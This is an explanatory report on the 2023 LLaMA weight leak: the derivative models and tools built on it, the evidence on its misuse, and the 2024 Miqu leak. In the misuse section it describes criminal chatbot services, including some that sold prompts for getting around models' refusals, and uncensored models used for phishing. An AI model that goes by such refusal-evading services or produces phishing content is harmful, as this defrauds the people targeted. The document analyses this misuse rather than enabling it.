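Meta also had reasons to release Llama 2 that did not depend on the leak. The researchers who built LLaMA had wanted to make it open source from the start, and Meta stood to gain from undercutting its competitors. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fortune (Robison, 2023) that a capable free model would make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price. The leak probably made the decision easier, but Meta might well have released Llama 2 anyway.

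Llama 2 probably reduced the demand for leaked copies of LLaMA more than Meta's notices had. Meta had trained the new model on 40% more data than LLaMA, and businesses could use it without worrying about where it came from. Cornwall said businesses would have "no need to hunt down illicit models".

Meta has since moved back towards keeping its models private. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, its first new model since Llama 4, as a hosted model without public weights. However, Willison (2026) reports that Meta published the weights of a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, that August.

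## The models and tools built on LLaMA

Within four weeks of the leak, programmers had LLaMA running on laptops and phones, and two university teams had turned it into chatbots for a few hundred dollars each. By late May, researchers could fine-tune the largest version on a single processor. The universities could probably have done this work without the leak, but most people who used the results needed the leaked weights.

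The table counts days from 3 March 2023, the date most outlets gave for the leak. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Date in 2023 | Days since leak | What appeared | Hardware | Cost | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 7 | llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA | A MacBook | Free | Not measured at first |
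| 12–14 March | 9–11 | LLaMA 7B on small devices | A Raspberry Pi and two phones | Free | 1 to 26 seconds per token |
| 13 March | 10 | Alpaca 7B | 8 A100s for 3 hours | Under $600 | 90 wins to 89 against an OpenAI model |
| 30 March | 27 | Vicuna 13B | 8 A100s for a day | About $300 | 92% of ChatGPT's score, with GPT-4 as judge |
| 23 May | 81 | QLoRA and Guanaco 65B | One 48 GB processor for 24 hours | Perhaps $40 | 99.3% of ChatGPT's score, with GPT-4 as judge |

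### Running LLaMA on ordinary computers

Meta's code for LLaMA required Nvidia processors, Willison recalls in *georgi-gerganov*, a collection of posts. Georgi Gerganov, an independent developer in Sofia, removed that requirement with llama.cpp, released on 10 March, which ran LLaMA on a MacBook using 4 bits per weight. He had written it in an evening and warned users, "I have no idea if it works correctly." It worked, partly because he had spent months on the underlying mathematics library and had already used it to run OpenAI's speech recognition model on ordinary computers.

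Quantisation helped with speed as well as memory. To produce one token, the computer has to read almost every weight, and for a single user this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The smallest LLaMA is 13.5 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4 GB at 4 bits. A computer that reads 100 GB per second would therefore need at least 0.135 seconds per token at 16 bits and about 0.04 seconds at 4 bits. An ordinary processor does arithmetic far more slowly than an A100, but with so little data to read, it could still generate text at a tolerable pace.

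In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, the programmer Willison (2023) described running the smallest model on a laptop on the day of the release and the 13-billion-weight version the next morning. The larger one, which had beaten GPT-3 on most of Meta's benchmarks, took up just under 8 GB. Willison had expected to wait a few more years to run a model of that class at home. The laptop was a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory, according to Willison's notes for *Saturday, 11th March 2023*. That is an expensive machine, but files of this size would also fit on much cheaper ones.

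Other programmers tried smaller devices over the next few days. Artem Andreenko ran the smallest LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, at about 10 seconds per token, so a 100-word reply would have taken more than 20 minutes. Anish Thite's Pixel 6 phone was slower, at 26 seconds per token. On 14 March, someone got an older Pixel 5 down to one second per token, or about two minutes for the same reply. By then, a developer called cocktailpeanut had released Dalai, which let people install and start LLaMA with two short commands.

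These demonstrations showed that the model would run, but not how well. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, noted on 13 March that no one had yet robustly compared the 4-bit files with the originals. Later tests on other models found that a good 4-bit format loses little quality.

### Alpaca's recipe and budget

LLaMA's first users had been disappointed that it continued text instead of answering questions, and running it at home didn't change that. OpenAI had dealt with this problem in its own models by paying people to write and rank answers. On 13 March, a Stanford team showed it could get suitable training examples much more cheaply from one of OpenAI's models.

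*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started with 175 tasks and answers that people had written for an earlier project. A script picked three at random and put them at the top of a list of 20, below some rules about variety and length. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 then continued the list from the fourth item, writing new instructions, such as a request for a poem or a summary, and their answers.

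Each completed list could add at most 17 tasks, so the team needed at least 3,000 or so lists to collect its 52,000 examples. OpenAI charged less than $500 for all the examples, or under one cent each. Paying writers $1 per example would have cost $52,000.

The team then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight A100 processors, which cost less than $100. Meta's original training of the same model had taken about 82,000 processor-hours, so the team's 24 were less than 0.1% of the computing that went into Alpaca.

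Five of Alpaca's creators compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. That was surprisingly good for such a small model, but with 179 comparisons the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, and the test covered only single requests such as writing an email. Alpaca also seemed to make things up more often than the OpenAI model. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, for example, it named Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

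Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research. LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, and OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. The team also said it had not designed adequate safety measures.

Stanford gave Alpaca's public demo a filter to block some harmful text and a watermark so that others could detect its output. On 21 March, eight days after the launch, the university took the demo down because of hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". The training code and the 52,000 examples, a 21.7 MB file, stayed public. Anyone with the weights of the smallest LLaMA model could therefore make another Alpaca for under $100, without the filter or the watermark.

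Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought people were underestimating the result. In a comment quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Alpaca*, he pointed to how cheaply Stanford had retrained a LLaMA model on OpenAI's inputs and outputs. A company that sells access to a model can keep its weights secret, but customers can still copy some of what its fine-tuning achieved. To do so, they need a good base model to train, and in March 2023 the best one available to outsiders was LLaMA.

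### Vicuna and its 92%

The next well-known chatbot, Vicuna, was trained on existing conversations between people and ChatGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how a team from Berkeley, Stanford and other universities collected about 70,000 of them from ShareGPT, a site where users posted them. The conversations were longer than Alpaca's examples and often included several questions and answers, so the team trained the model on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, four times Alpaca's limit.

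Longer passages need more memory and time. The team cut the cost of training the 13-billion-weight version from around $1,000 to $300 by renting spare processors that the cloud company could take back without notice. When that happened, software resumed the training elsewhere.

LMSYS used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to score answers to 80 questions, each out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 in total and ChatGPT 693, which gives the 92% in the table. The team called the test "fun and non-scientific" and warned in its announcement that GPT-4 was not very good at marking code and mathematics.

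The percentage also understates the gap. In another pairing from the same test, the original 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 513 against Vicuna's 694, or 74%. If a model with no training as a chatbot scores that high, most of the scale covers models that few people would want to use, and a difference of 8% near the top can matter a lot.

### How QLoRA fitted the largest model on one processor

Alpaca and Vicuna used the smaller versions of LLaMA because fine-tuning the largest in the ordinary way takes more than 780 GB of memory, according to Dettmers and colleagues. That is about 12 bytes per weight, which matches a common training method that uses 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for the direction in which to adjust it and 8 for two running averages of past adjustments. Holding all of that would take at least ten 80 GB A100s.

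Low-rank adapters remove most of this burden by leaving the original weights fixed. For the smallest LLaMA, a typical adapter is 26 MB. Hobbyists could therefore fine-tune the models too. One project, *a full pipeline to finetune Vicuna LLM with LoRA and RLHF*, used what its author called a "poor person's card", a gaming card with 12 GB of memory.

With adapters, the fixed model takes up more memory than anything else. At 16 bits per weight, the largest LLaMA is still too big for one A100, so QLoRA stores it at 4 bits. Each training step changes a weight only slightly, and a 4-bit number can't record such a small change, so this would not work in ordinary fine-tuning. In QLoRA the changes go into the adapters, which keep 16 bits. The program converts each table of 4-bit weights back to 16 bits when a calculation requires it, then works out how to adjust the adapters.

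Dettmers and colleagues also designed a 4-bit format to suit the weights. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and most weights are close to zero, so evenly spaced values would leave the outer ones almost unused. The new format puts more of the values near zero, so that each represents about the same number of weights. Every block of 64 weights also needs a scaling number, which adds half a bit per weight if stored in 32 bits. Compressing the scaling numbers saved about 3 GB on the largest model. That brings the stored weights to roughly 34 GB and leaves room on a 48 GB processor for the adapters and the calculations. If a long passage of text needs more, the program temporarily moves some data to the computer's main memory.

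The compression had almost no effect on accuracy. Across the four sizes of LLaMA and two training datasets, models fine-tuned with QLoRA averaged 53.1% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, compared with 53.0% for models fine-tuned with 16-bit adapters. But the team had to attach adapters to every layer, because the usual practice of adapting only some of the tables gave worse results than full fine-tuning.

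The team's best chatbots, called Guanaco, learned from about 9,000 conversations that volunteers wrote, so they didn't depend on the output of a commercial model. The largest one trained for 24 hours, which would cost less than $40 at the rate implied by Vicuna's bill, about $1.56 per processor-hour. The 33-billion-weight version took under 12 hours to train on a 24 GB consumer card.

GPT-4 gave the largest Guanaco 99.3% of ChatGPT's score, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. But GPT-4 tended to give higher scores to whichever answer came first, so the figure was 96.7% in one order and 101.9% in the other. Human raters ranked the smallest Guanaco third of eight chatbots, while GPT-4 ranked it last. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy. Their human ratings implied that the largest Guanaco would beat GPT-4 in about 30% of comparisons.

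Fine-tuning had improved how these models responded to users without adding much to their knowledge. The largest LLaMA scored 63.4% on MMLU before it was fine-tuned into Guanaco and 62.2% afterwards. What people could build for $40 or $300 therefore depended heavily on the weights they started with.

### Delta weights

The university teams wanted to share their chatbots, but LLaMA's licence did not allow them to pass on Meta's weights. Several published only the difference between their model's weights and LLaMA's, which they called delta weights. Users had to find a copy of LLaMA and add the delta weights to it.

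Here is how this works for three weights, with invented numbers:

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, from Meta | 0.137 | −0.052 | 0.310 |
| Delta, from the university | 0.004 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| Sum, the finished chatbot | 0.141 | −0.052 | 0.298 |

Someone who has only the delta knows that the first weight went up by 0.004, but not whether it started at 0.137 or at −0.9. The delta is useless as a language model until the user adds it to the right base. Unlike an adapter, it is as large as the model, because it contains a number for every weight. Merging the delta for the 13-billion-weight Vicuna with LLaMA took about 60 GB of memory, more than most home computers had, although a slower method needed less than 16 GB.

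LMSYS published Vicuna's first weights this way. Stanford had asked Meta for guidance on sharing Alpaca's weights, and Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* page also offers them as a difference from LLaMA's. The teams understood this method to respect the licence because they never distributed Meta's own weights. In principle, it also let Meta control who could use the chatbots, since users were supposed to apply to Meta for the original LLaMA weights.

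Meta often didn't reply to requests for the weights. *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag*, an article on the technology site Hackster, criticized the application process for having no stated criteria and said some applicants might never hear back. In *Prepare Vicuna Weights*, the user cleblainclb wrote that they had requested the weights to use a Vicuna delta and received no answer, and asked for an alternative that was "really open".

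The leaked copies were an obvious alternative. MiniGPT-4, which a team at a Saudi university released in April, combined Vicuna with a system for interpreting images. Its own download was only 45 MB, as Willison noted in *MiniGPT-4*, but users also needed Vicuna and LLaMA. The project's instructions, *How to Prepare Vicuna Weight*, said the team could not distribute LLaMA because of Meta's rules and told readers to get it through Hugging Face's guide "or from the Internet". The hobbyist project with the 12 GB card took its LLaMA from a Hugging Face account called decapoda-research, which was not Meta's.

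Some users then published weights with the delta already added, so that others would not have to do it themselves. One merged a Vicuna delta with LLaMA and posted the result on Hugging Face under the original *Vicuna Model Card*. Another, wangrongsheng, offered converted weights in *MiniGPT-4-LLaMA* and told readers in Chinese that they would not need LLaMA or the delta.

These merged copies also undermined the purpose of the deltas. Anyone with a merged Vicuna and the public delta could subtract the delta and recover LLaMA, apart from small rounding errors. In the example, 0.141 − 0.004 gives Meta's original 0.137.

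On 22 June, the Vicuna team itself stopped using deltas and published a new version, still built on LLaMA, as complete weights. This was almost four weeks before Meta released Llama 2.

### Google's "no moat" memo

On 4 May, two months after the leak, the research firm SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. Willison, in *LLMs on personal devices*, called the document "something of a bombshell". It expressed a Google researcher's personal opinion, not company policy.

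The memo argued that Google and OpenAI had been watching each other while open-source developers overtook both. Since the LLaMA leak, people with very small budgets had solved problems that the large companies still considered difficult, such as running models on phones and adapting them in an evening. The author singled out low-rank adapters as a technique Google had neglected, and doubted that customers would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. In this account, Meta benefited most, because so many people were working unpaid to improve a model it had designed.

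The memo was right about how quickly costs had fallen. Its case that quality had nearly caught up was weaker, because it relied partly on the scores GPT-4 gave Vicuna. Three weeks later, Dettmers and colleagues published results showing how unreliable such scores were and how far Guanaco remained behind GPT-4. The memo also gave little weight to the cost of making the next base model. Hobbyists could improve LLaMA cheaply, but none of them could have trained it, and they depended on a large organisation to supply a better one. Closed models have kept a short lead since then.

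### How much of this the leak caused

Alpaca, Vicuna and QLoRA would probably have appeared without the leak. Meta had invited academics to apply for access to LLaMA, and the researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington fit that description. They also behaved like licence holders by asking Meta for guidance, publishing weight deltas and limiting commercial use. In the notes to the QLoRA code, Dettmers and colleagues thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA and told users that they needed their own access to it.

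The leak mattered more for everyone else. Meta approved far fewer requests than it received, and hobbyists were not among the groups it had invited. An approved researcher could have written llama.cpp, which contains no weights, but without the leak only a few thousand people could have used it with LLaMA. The runs on phones and hobbyist computers, the merged copies and the home-made fine-tunes are the work most likely to have depended on leaked files.

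The authorised and unauthorised work also reinforced each other. Universities published recipes, data and deltas that were legal to download, and the leak gave the public the LLaMA weights needed to use them. By 18 March, Replicate's *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023) reported that people had built "a ridiculous amount of stuff" around the model, even though its weights had not been widely released, at least legitimately.

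Without the leak, hobbyists would have used the same tools on other models. By 31 March, Gerganov's software could also run Cerebras-GPT, whose licence allowed any use. Falcon was available by June and Llama 2 in July, so the leak gave the public a good base model roughly three to four and a half months early. This estimate assumes that Meta would have released Llama 2 openly even without the leak, which is uncertain.

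There seems to be no complete count of the derivatives people made in those months. Dettmers and colleagues alone published 32 adapters for LLaMA, one for each combination of eight datasets and four model sizes. A count of pages on Hugging Face would include the same chatbot several times if users had posted it as a delta, a merged model and a 4-bit file. It would also miss models that people kept private or later deleted, which might include some of the harmful ones.

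By the summer, the LLaMA family included at least three generations of models. StableVicuna, for example, was a fine-tune of Vicuna, and its makers published its weights as differences from LLaMA's. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, lists LLaMA's weights as not openly available but notes that a leaked version is "in wide circulation".

llama.cpp has outlasted the model it was written for. It now runs models from many developers, underlies popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, and had more than 109,000 stars on GitHub by May 2026. Its core team joined Hugging Face that February. Gerganov might have built something similar around another model, but LLaMA was the first one good enough to make large numbers of people want to run it at home.

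## Predicted and recorded misuse of LLaMA

Fraudsters could use the same programs and recipes that let hobbyists run LLaMA at home, and in March 2023 people disagreed about how many would. The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish expected many. "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," he tweeted after the leak, in a post quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact*. Phishing messages trick people into handing over passwords or money, and a language model can write a different one for each target at almost no cost. Ladish also called open-sourcing such models a terrible idea, according to The Verge Today.

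Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a newsletter quoted by CyberScoop that nobody knew everything these models could do, and that each widely distributed model therefore gave people another chance to discover a dangerous ability.

### The case for doubting a wave of misuse

In their essay *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were sceptical of the predicted misuse. They pointed out that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been public for years and that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use. Yet they knew of no documented case outside a research study.

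They didn't think this was because nobody was looking, since the press had reported plenty of misuse by people who wanted to save time or make money, including students who cheated on homework and a news site that published error-filled financial advice. That kind of misuse doesn't require open weights, because OpenAI can train ChatGPT to refuse to write misinformation but can't stop it from writing essays.

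Kapoor and Narayanan argued that writing the messages was never the expensive part of spam or disinformation. A spammer's harder task is to find the few people who will fall for a scam. They first cited a paper claiming that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only gullible people reply. They later added an objection from Jenna Burrell, who drew on years of fieldwork to argue that scammers' stories had become more plausible over time. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted this as a good reason not to rely on the paper. Losing that support weakened their argument about spam but not the one about disinformation.

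They also proposed that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months. Evidence that open models enabled more malware in real attacks than ChatGPT already did would, in their view, count against releasing such models.

Shawn Presser, who set up the mirror of LLaMA, told The Verge that the benefits of such technology would outweigh the harms "by at least 10 to 1". In the transcript published by shawwn, Presser argued that using a language model for evil takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack. But Presser could imagine one serious abuse, a program that phones elderly people all day to trick them out of their bank details.

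The accuracy of these forecasts is hard to compare. Presser's ratio was about AI in general over the long term, so no record of LLaMA's misuse could confirm or refute it. Ladish gave no date or number. Only Kapoor and Narayanan said what evidence would change their minds and roughly when to look for it.

### Criminal services mostly used OpenAI's models

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on early criminal use in *Malla*, their name for malicious services that run on language models. The Indiana University Bloomington team collected 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Of these, 25 advertised a total of 14 services that offered to write malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites. The researchers obtained working samples of nine of the services.

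They also searched Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can set up a chatbot on an existing model, and found 198 projects that produced usable malicious content when tested. The sites' pages listed the model behind each project. To identify the models behind the paid services, the team read source code, watched network traffic and, in three cases, trained a classifier to recognise which of six candidate models had generated a response.

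| Model behind the chatbot | Paid services | Public projects | Connection with LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | 3 | 174 | None |
| OpenAI's Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 | 3 | 0 | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 0 | 6 | None |
| Two of Anthropic's Claude models | 0 | 16 | None |
| Pygmalion-13B | 0 | 2 | Fine-tuned from LLaMA or Llama 2 |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 1 | 0 | Fine-tuned from Llama 2 |

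The table leaves out two of the nine sampled services, those that supplied prompts for getting around a model's refusals. Of the 205 chatbots listed, 202 ran on models whose weights OpenAI or Anthropic had kept private. At most two ran on a descendant of the leaked LLaMA, and even those are doubtful. Lin and colleagues describe Pygmalion-13B as a fine-tune of Meta's Llama-13B, but they cite the download page for Pygmalion-2, a later model based on Llama 2.

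Criminals had little reason to prefer LLaMA. When Lin and colleagues compared the models without safeguards, the two Davinci models did better than Pygmalion and Luna at malicious code and phishing. Hosted models also needed no special hardware, and users could often bypass their refusals easily. The U.S. Senate letter to Meta had acknowledged that people were already misusing ChatGPT for malware and phishing.

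However, the sample has an important bias because Lin and colleagues could find only chatbots that someone had advertised or put on a public site. On Poe and FlowGPT, people chose from the models those sites offered. The sample would not include a fraudster who privately ran LLaMA on a laptop.

The study shows one practical difference between hosted and downloadable models. When OpenAI retired the two Davinci models in January 2024, the three services that relied on them stopped working, but FreedomGPT, which was built on the downloadable Llama 2, was still running that March. Control over a hosted model only limits misuse if someone exercises it, however. The researchers reported their findings to Poe and FlowGPT in the autumn of 2023, and 150 of the 198 projects were still available the following March.

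WormGPT, perhaps the best-known of these services, took in $28,325 in less than two months. Some of that money probably came from defrauding customers, since Lin and colleagues paid for access and never received it, and other customers complained of the same thing. According to *Uncensored LLMs*, a page by the security company CybelAngel, WormGPT was based on GPT-J, which Kapoor and Narayanan had named as a long-available alternative to LLaMA.

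### Whether the phishing was any good

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the services' output would fool people. They showed 83 American adults genuine emails, older phishing emails and phishing emails written by the criminal chatbots. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of the older ones. For fake websites, the figures were 73% and 58%.

The chatbots' emails tended to urgently demand account details or money, which made people suspicious. The older emails more often invited a reply or offered a document. The comparison left out sender addresses and links, which people often use to spot a fake. It also tested generic messages, whereas Ladish had warned of personalised ones.

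The team then checked whether the chatbots had been used in real attacks by comparing its samples with 71 phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages reported since November 2022. None was similar enough to count as a match. This is weak evidence, because a language model seldom writes the same email twice and 71 emails is a tiny sample of the world's phishing.

Kapoor and Narayanan's observation that nobody had documented malicious use was soon out of date for language models in general. The first advertisement in the study appeared on 12 April 2023, about five weeks after their essay. Their scepticism has held up better as a prediction about LLaMA, since no public police or academic finding appears to connect a particular fraud with the leaked weights.

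### Sexual chatbots

Sexual chatbots are the clearest recorded use of the leaked model that many people would object to. In June 2023, The Washington Post described one called Allie, whose creator had built it on LLaMA, according to Futurism. The newspaper also reported that people on YouTube were teaching viewers to build "uncensored" chatbots with a LLaMA derivative called GPT-4 x Alpaca. Meta came unusually close to tying a specific use to the leak when a spokeswoman said, in a passage reproduced by Quoras, that this model "was obtained and made public outside of our approval process".

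Developers of these chatbots said much the same. For *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, published in Fortune, Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) interviewed 18 developers and founders. Jerry Meng, who created the chatbot Kindroid, said the leak had been "pivotal in getting it in the hands of tinkerers". The creator of another chatbot, Allie, called the improvement from earlier open models to the first LLaMA "huge". The founders of eight such services said they used or had used Meta's models.

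Sexual chatbots for adults are not necessarily harmful, but the most serious finding in the Fortune report was that the site Chub AI had more than 500 text scenarios of sexual role play with children. The criminologist Paul Bleakley feared that chatbots offering such scenarios would make real abuse more likely. Jacob Appel, who teaches psychiatric ethics, thought they might protect children but said it was too early to know.

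Chub opened in March 2023 as a site for sharing scenarios. That July it launched its own chatbots on Llama 2, which Meta had just released openly, so its chat service did not depend on the leak. Chub's founder told Weiss and Sternlicht that the open release had set off something like a gold rush because the licence allowed commercial use. By the January 2024 Fortune report, the site was earning more than $1 million a year.

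Developers had also built sexual chatbots on OpenAI's models first, by getting around the refusals, but OpenAI kept shutting them out. LLaMA removed that risk because Meta could not block a copy on someone else's computer. The leak probably let hobbyists start a few months earlier, and the businesses that followed could use Llama 2.

### Which model was behind ChatBIT

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Meta model into a chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta had released some of its models openly by then, so whether the leak was involved depends on which model the researchers used, and published accounts disagree about that.

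Pomfret and Pang wrote in Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that the base model was "Llama 2 13B", released in February 2023. The name and date don't match, because Meta announced the original LLaMA that February and Llama 2 in July. The Japan Times' version refers to "an earlier Llama 2 13B", which looks like an incomplete correction. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* summarised the same report but named the model as Llama-13B.

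The Chinese paper's abstract suggests that the base model was the original LLaMA, not Llama 2. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 military dialogues collected online. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) calls the base a version of Llama 2 but cites Meta's February 2023 paper and gives the training data as one trillion tokens. That figure fits the original 13-billion-weight model, since Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (Acen, 2025) repeats the mistake of naming Llama 2.

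ChatBIT was probably built on the original LLaMA, but that doesn't show its makers used a leaked copy. Three of the six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University, and Meta had invited academics to apply for access. They could equally have downloaded one of the unofficial copies on Hugging Face. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but that doesn't establish how the authors got the files.

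ChatBIT was also probably not much of a military advance. Zhang and colleagues reported that it beat the 13-billion-weight Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model fine-tuned on military dialogues would probably pick up the right phrases. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 dialogues "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train other models. That comparison is slightly unfair, because fine-tuning takes far less data than the original training, and Stanford had made Alpaca with 52,000 examples. But Pineau had reason to ask what new abilities the chatbot had gained. Pomfret and Pang noted that the paper did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

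Chinese military researchers had other models to choose from. Reuters found a separate paper in which employees of a state aircraft maker used Llama 2 for electronic warfare research. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, concluded that China's military and defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools on both proprietary and open models, some of them foreign. If LLaMA had never leaked, the ChatBIT researchers could have fine-tuned another model by 2024, probably a better one.

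### Why harm is hard to trace to the leak

The developer has no record of what people ask a private copy, so investigators have only the output, and they can't tell from a phishing email which model wrote it. Chatbots built on LLaMA are particularly hard to recognise because their makers trained several of them on text from OpenAI's models, so they tend to write like OpenAI's.

Investigators can sometimes identify the model used. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found that a Russian influence network called CopyCop was probably running two uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own machines to write articles. Meta had released Llama 3 openly, so this use did not result from the 2023 leak, but it shows that propagandists see some value in a model that no provider can switch off.

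Even if LLaMA were firmly identified as the model used, that would not be enough to blame the leak. The leaked files were identical to those Meta sent to approved applicants, so the model's output can't show whether a copy came from the leak or from Meta.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that misuse was rare. Kapoor and Narayanan's colleague Matt Salganik compared the problem to counting wildlife. Biologists adjust their counts for species that are harder to spot, and malicious users may be harder to spot than students who cheat. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that software can detect machine-written text fairly well in bulk, and that a spammer who worked hard to evade detection might find it cheaper to write by hand. Such software would help reveal a flood of machine-written spam, but not which model wrote it.

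The lack of reports is stronger evidence against misuse if each case was likely to come to light. Suppose each criminal campaign using LLaMA had a 1% chance of being detected, traced to the model and reported publicly. With 100 independent campaigns, the chance of no reports would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 campaigns, it would be about 1 in 23,000. But if the chance per campaign were only 0.1%, there would be a 37% chance of no reports even with 1,000 campaigns. Nobody knows the true figure, so the lack of reports doesn't rule out a modest amount of hidden misuse, or perhaps a good deal.

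The leak also added less harm than people did with the leaked weights, because some of them would have done the same with another model. Fraudsters had GPT-J before March 2023 and could use OpenAI's better models throughout. The leak therefore made the most difference to people whom hosted services kept banning, in the few months before Falcon and Llama 2 came out. Makers of sexual chatbots are the only known group like this. The evidence suggests that the leak added a little harm, mostly by helping these makers start sooner, and shows no sign of the wave of phishing that Ladish expected from LLaMA.

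## The leak of Mistral's Miqu in January 2024

In late January 2024, ten months after LLaMA leaked, someone posted a language model with about 70 billion weights on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and that a customer's employee had leaked it. He suggested that the leaker credit Mistral, and the company made no public attempt to get the model back.

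### From the upload to Mensch's statement

An account called miqudev posted the model. VentureBeat dated the upload to "on or about January 28", and Second State, a software company, wrote on the day of Mensch's statement that miqudev had released the model six days earlier, which would be the 25th. But miqudev's repository, *miqu-1-70b*, was created on 26 January, and probably few people noticed it until the 28th, when an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan. VentureBeat thought that this user might also have been miqudev.

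miqudev uploaded a 25.5 GB file first and later added two more, of 41.4 GB and 48.8 GB. All three held the same model, quantised to roughly 3, 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight. At 16 bits it would have taken up about 138 GB, and that version doesn't appear to have leaked.

The description on Hugging Face's *miqu 70b* page was a few lines long. It called the model the first in a "potential series" and told users to write prompts in Mistral's format. It warned them not to change the settings that let the model handle passages of up to 32,000 tokens.

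People immediately began to guess where the model came from. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan, asked on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". Many hoped it was Mistral Medium, the company's best model at the time, which customers could use only through an API. Others suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose. The company had a habit of releasing models without explanation. In December 2023, as Willison describes, it announced its open-weight model Mixtral by tweeting only a link to an 87 GB torrent. But Mistral posted that link from its own account, so it had little reason to use an anonymous one for Miqu.

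Mensch answered the question on X. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", who had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy. He said Mistral had retrained Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers. Retraining meant starting from the weights Meta had published instead of random numbers. The main training finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the leaked model was about four months old.

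Some reports went further than Mensch. Smol AI's *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint* stated the popular theory as fact in its headline. The theory may be correct, since an early model for selected customers could well have been a forerunner of Mistral Medium, but Mensch's statement didn't mention Mistral Medium.

Mistral had given its weights to far fewer recipients than Meta, which approved thousands of people for LLaMA. But each of Mistral's customers was an organisation, and any staff member who could open the files could copy them. Mistral may not have known how many people had access.

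### Clues in the files and the answers

Before Mensch spoke, outsiders had several reasons to think the model combined Mistral's work with Meta's. The prompt format was only weak evidence of Mistral's involvement, because miqudev could have written anything on the page and Mistral's format closely resembles the one Meta used for the chat version of Llama 2.

The files pointed to Llama 2. They had the same shape as Llama 2 70B, and programs written for Llama models could load them. A user called 152334H, who converted the files to another format, published sample code that used Llama 2's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens and numbers each one. If the model had been trained with a different tokenizer, those numbers would have stood for the wrong pieces of text and the model would have produced nonsense.

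Users who tried both models also thought that Miqu answered much as Mistral Medium did. This suggested that the two were related, but someone could have produced the same resemblance by fine-tuning Llama 2 on Mistral Medium's answers, as Stanford had trained Alpaca on OpenAI's. Their weights would be better evidence of which model Miqu started from.

### Testing Miqu's ancestry

A year after the leak, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues published such a comparison in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Their test relies on the order of the units inside a neural network being arbitrary.

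Each layer of Llama 2 70B contains 28,672 hidden units, each with its own row of weights that determines what it responds to. Reordering the units, along with the weights applied to their outputs, would not change the model's behavior. There is therefore no reason to expect two models trained from different random starting weights to have similar units in the same positions. If a company retrains an existing model, however, each unit usually remains more similar to its original version than to any other unit.

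The test takes the same layer from two models and measures how similar each row in one is to each row in the other. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. Here is an invented example with four units.

| Unit in the first model | Its partner in a retrained copy | Its partner in an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

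A rank correlation measures how well the pairing preserves the order. The formula is r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of units and d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's. For the retrained copy, every d is zero, so r is 1. For the unrelated model, the squared distances are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so r = 1 − 60/60 = 0.

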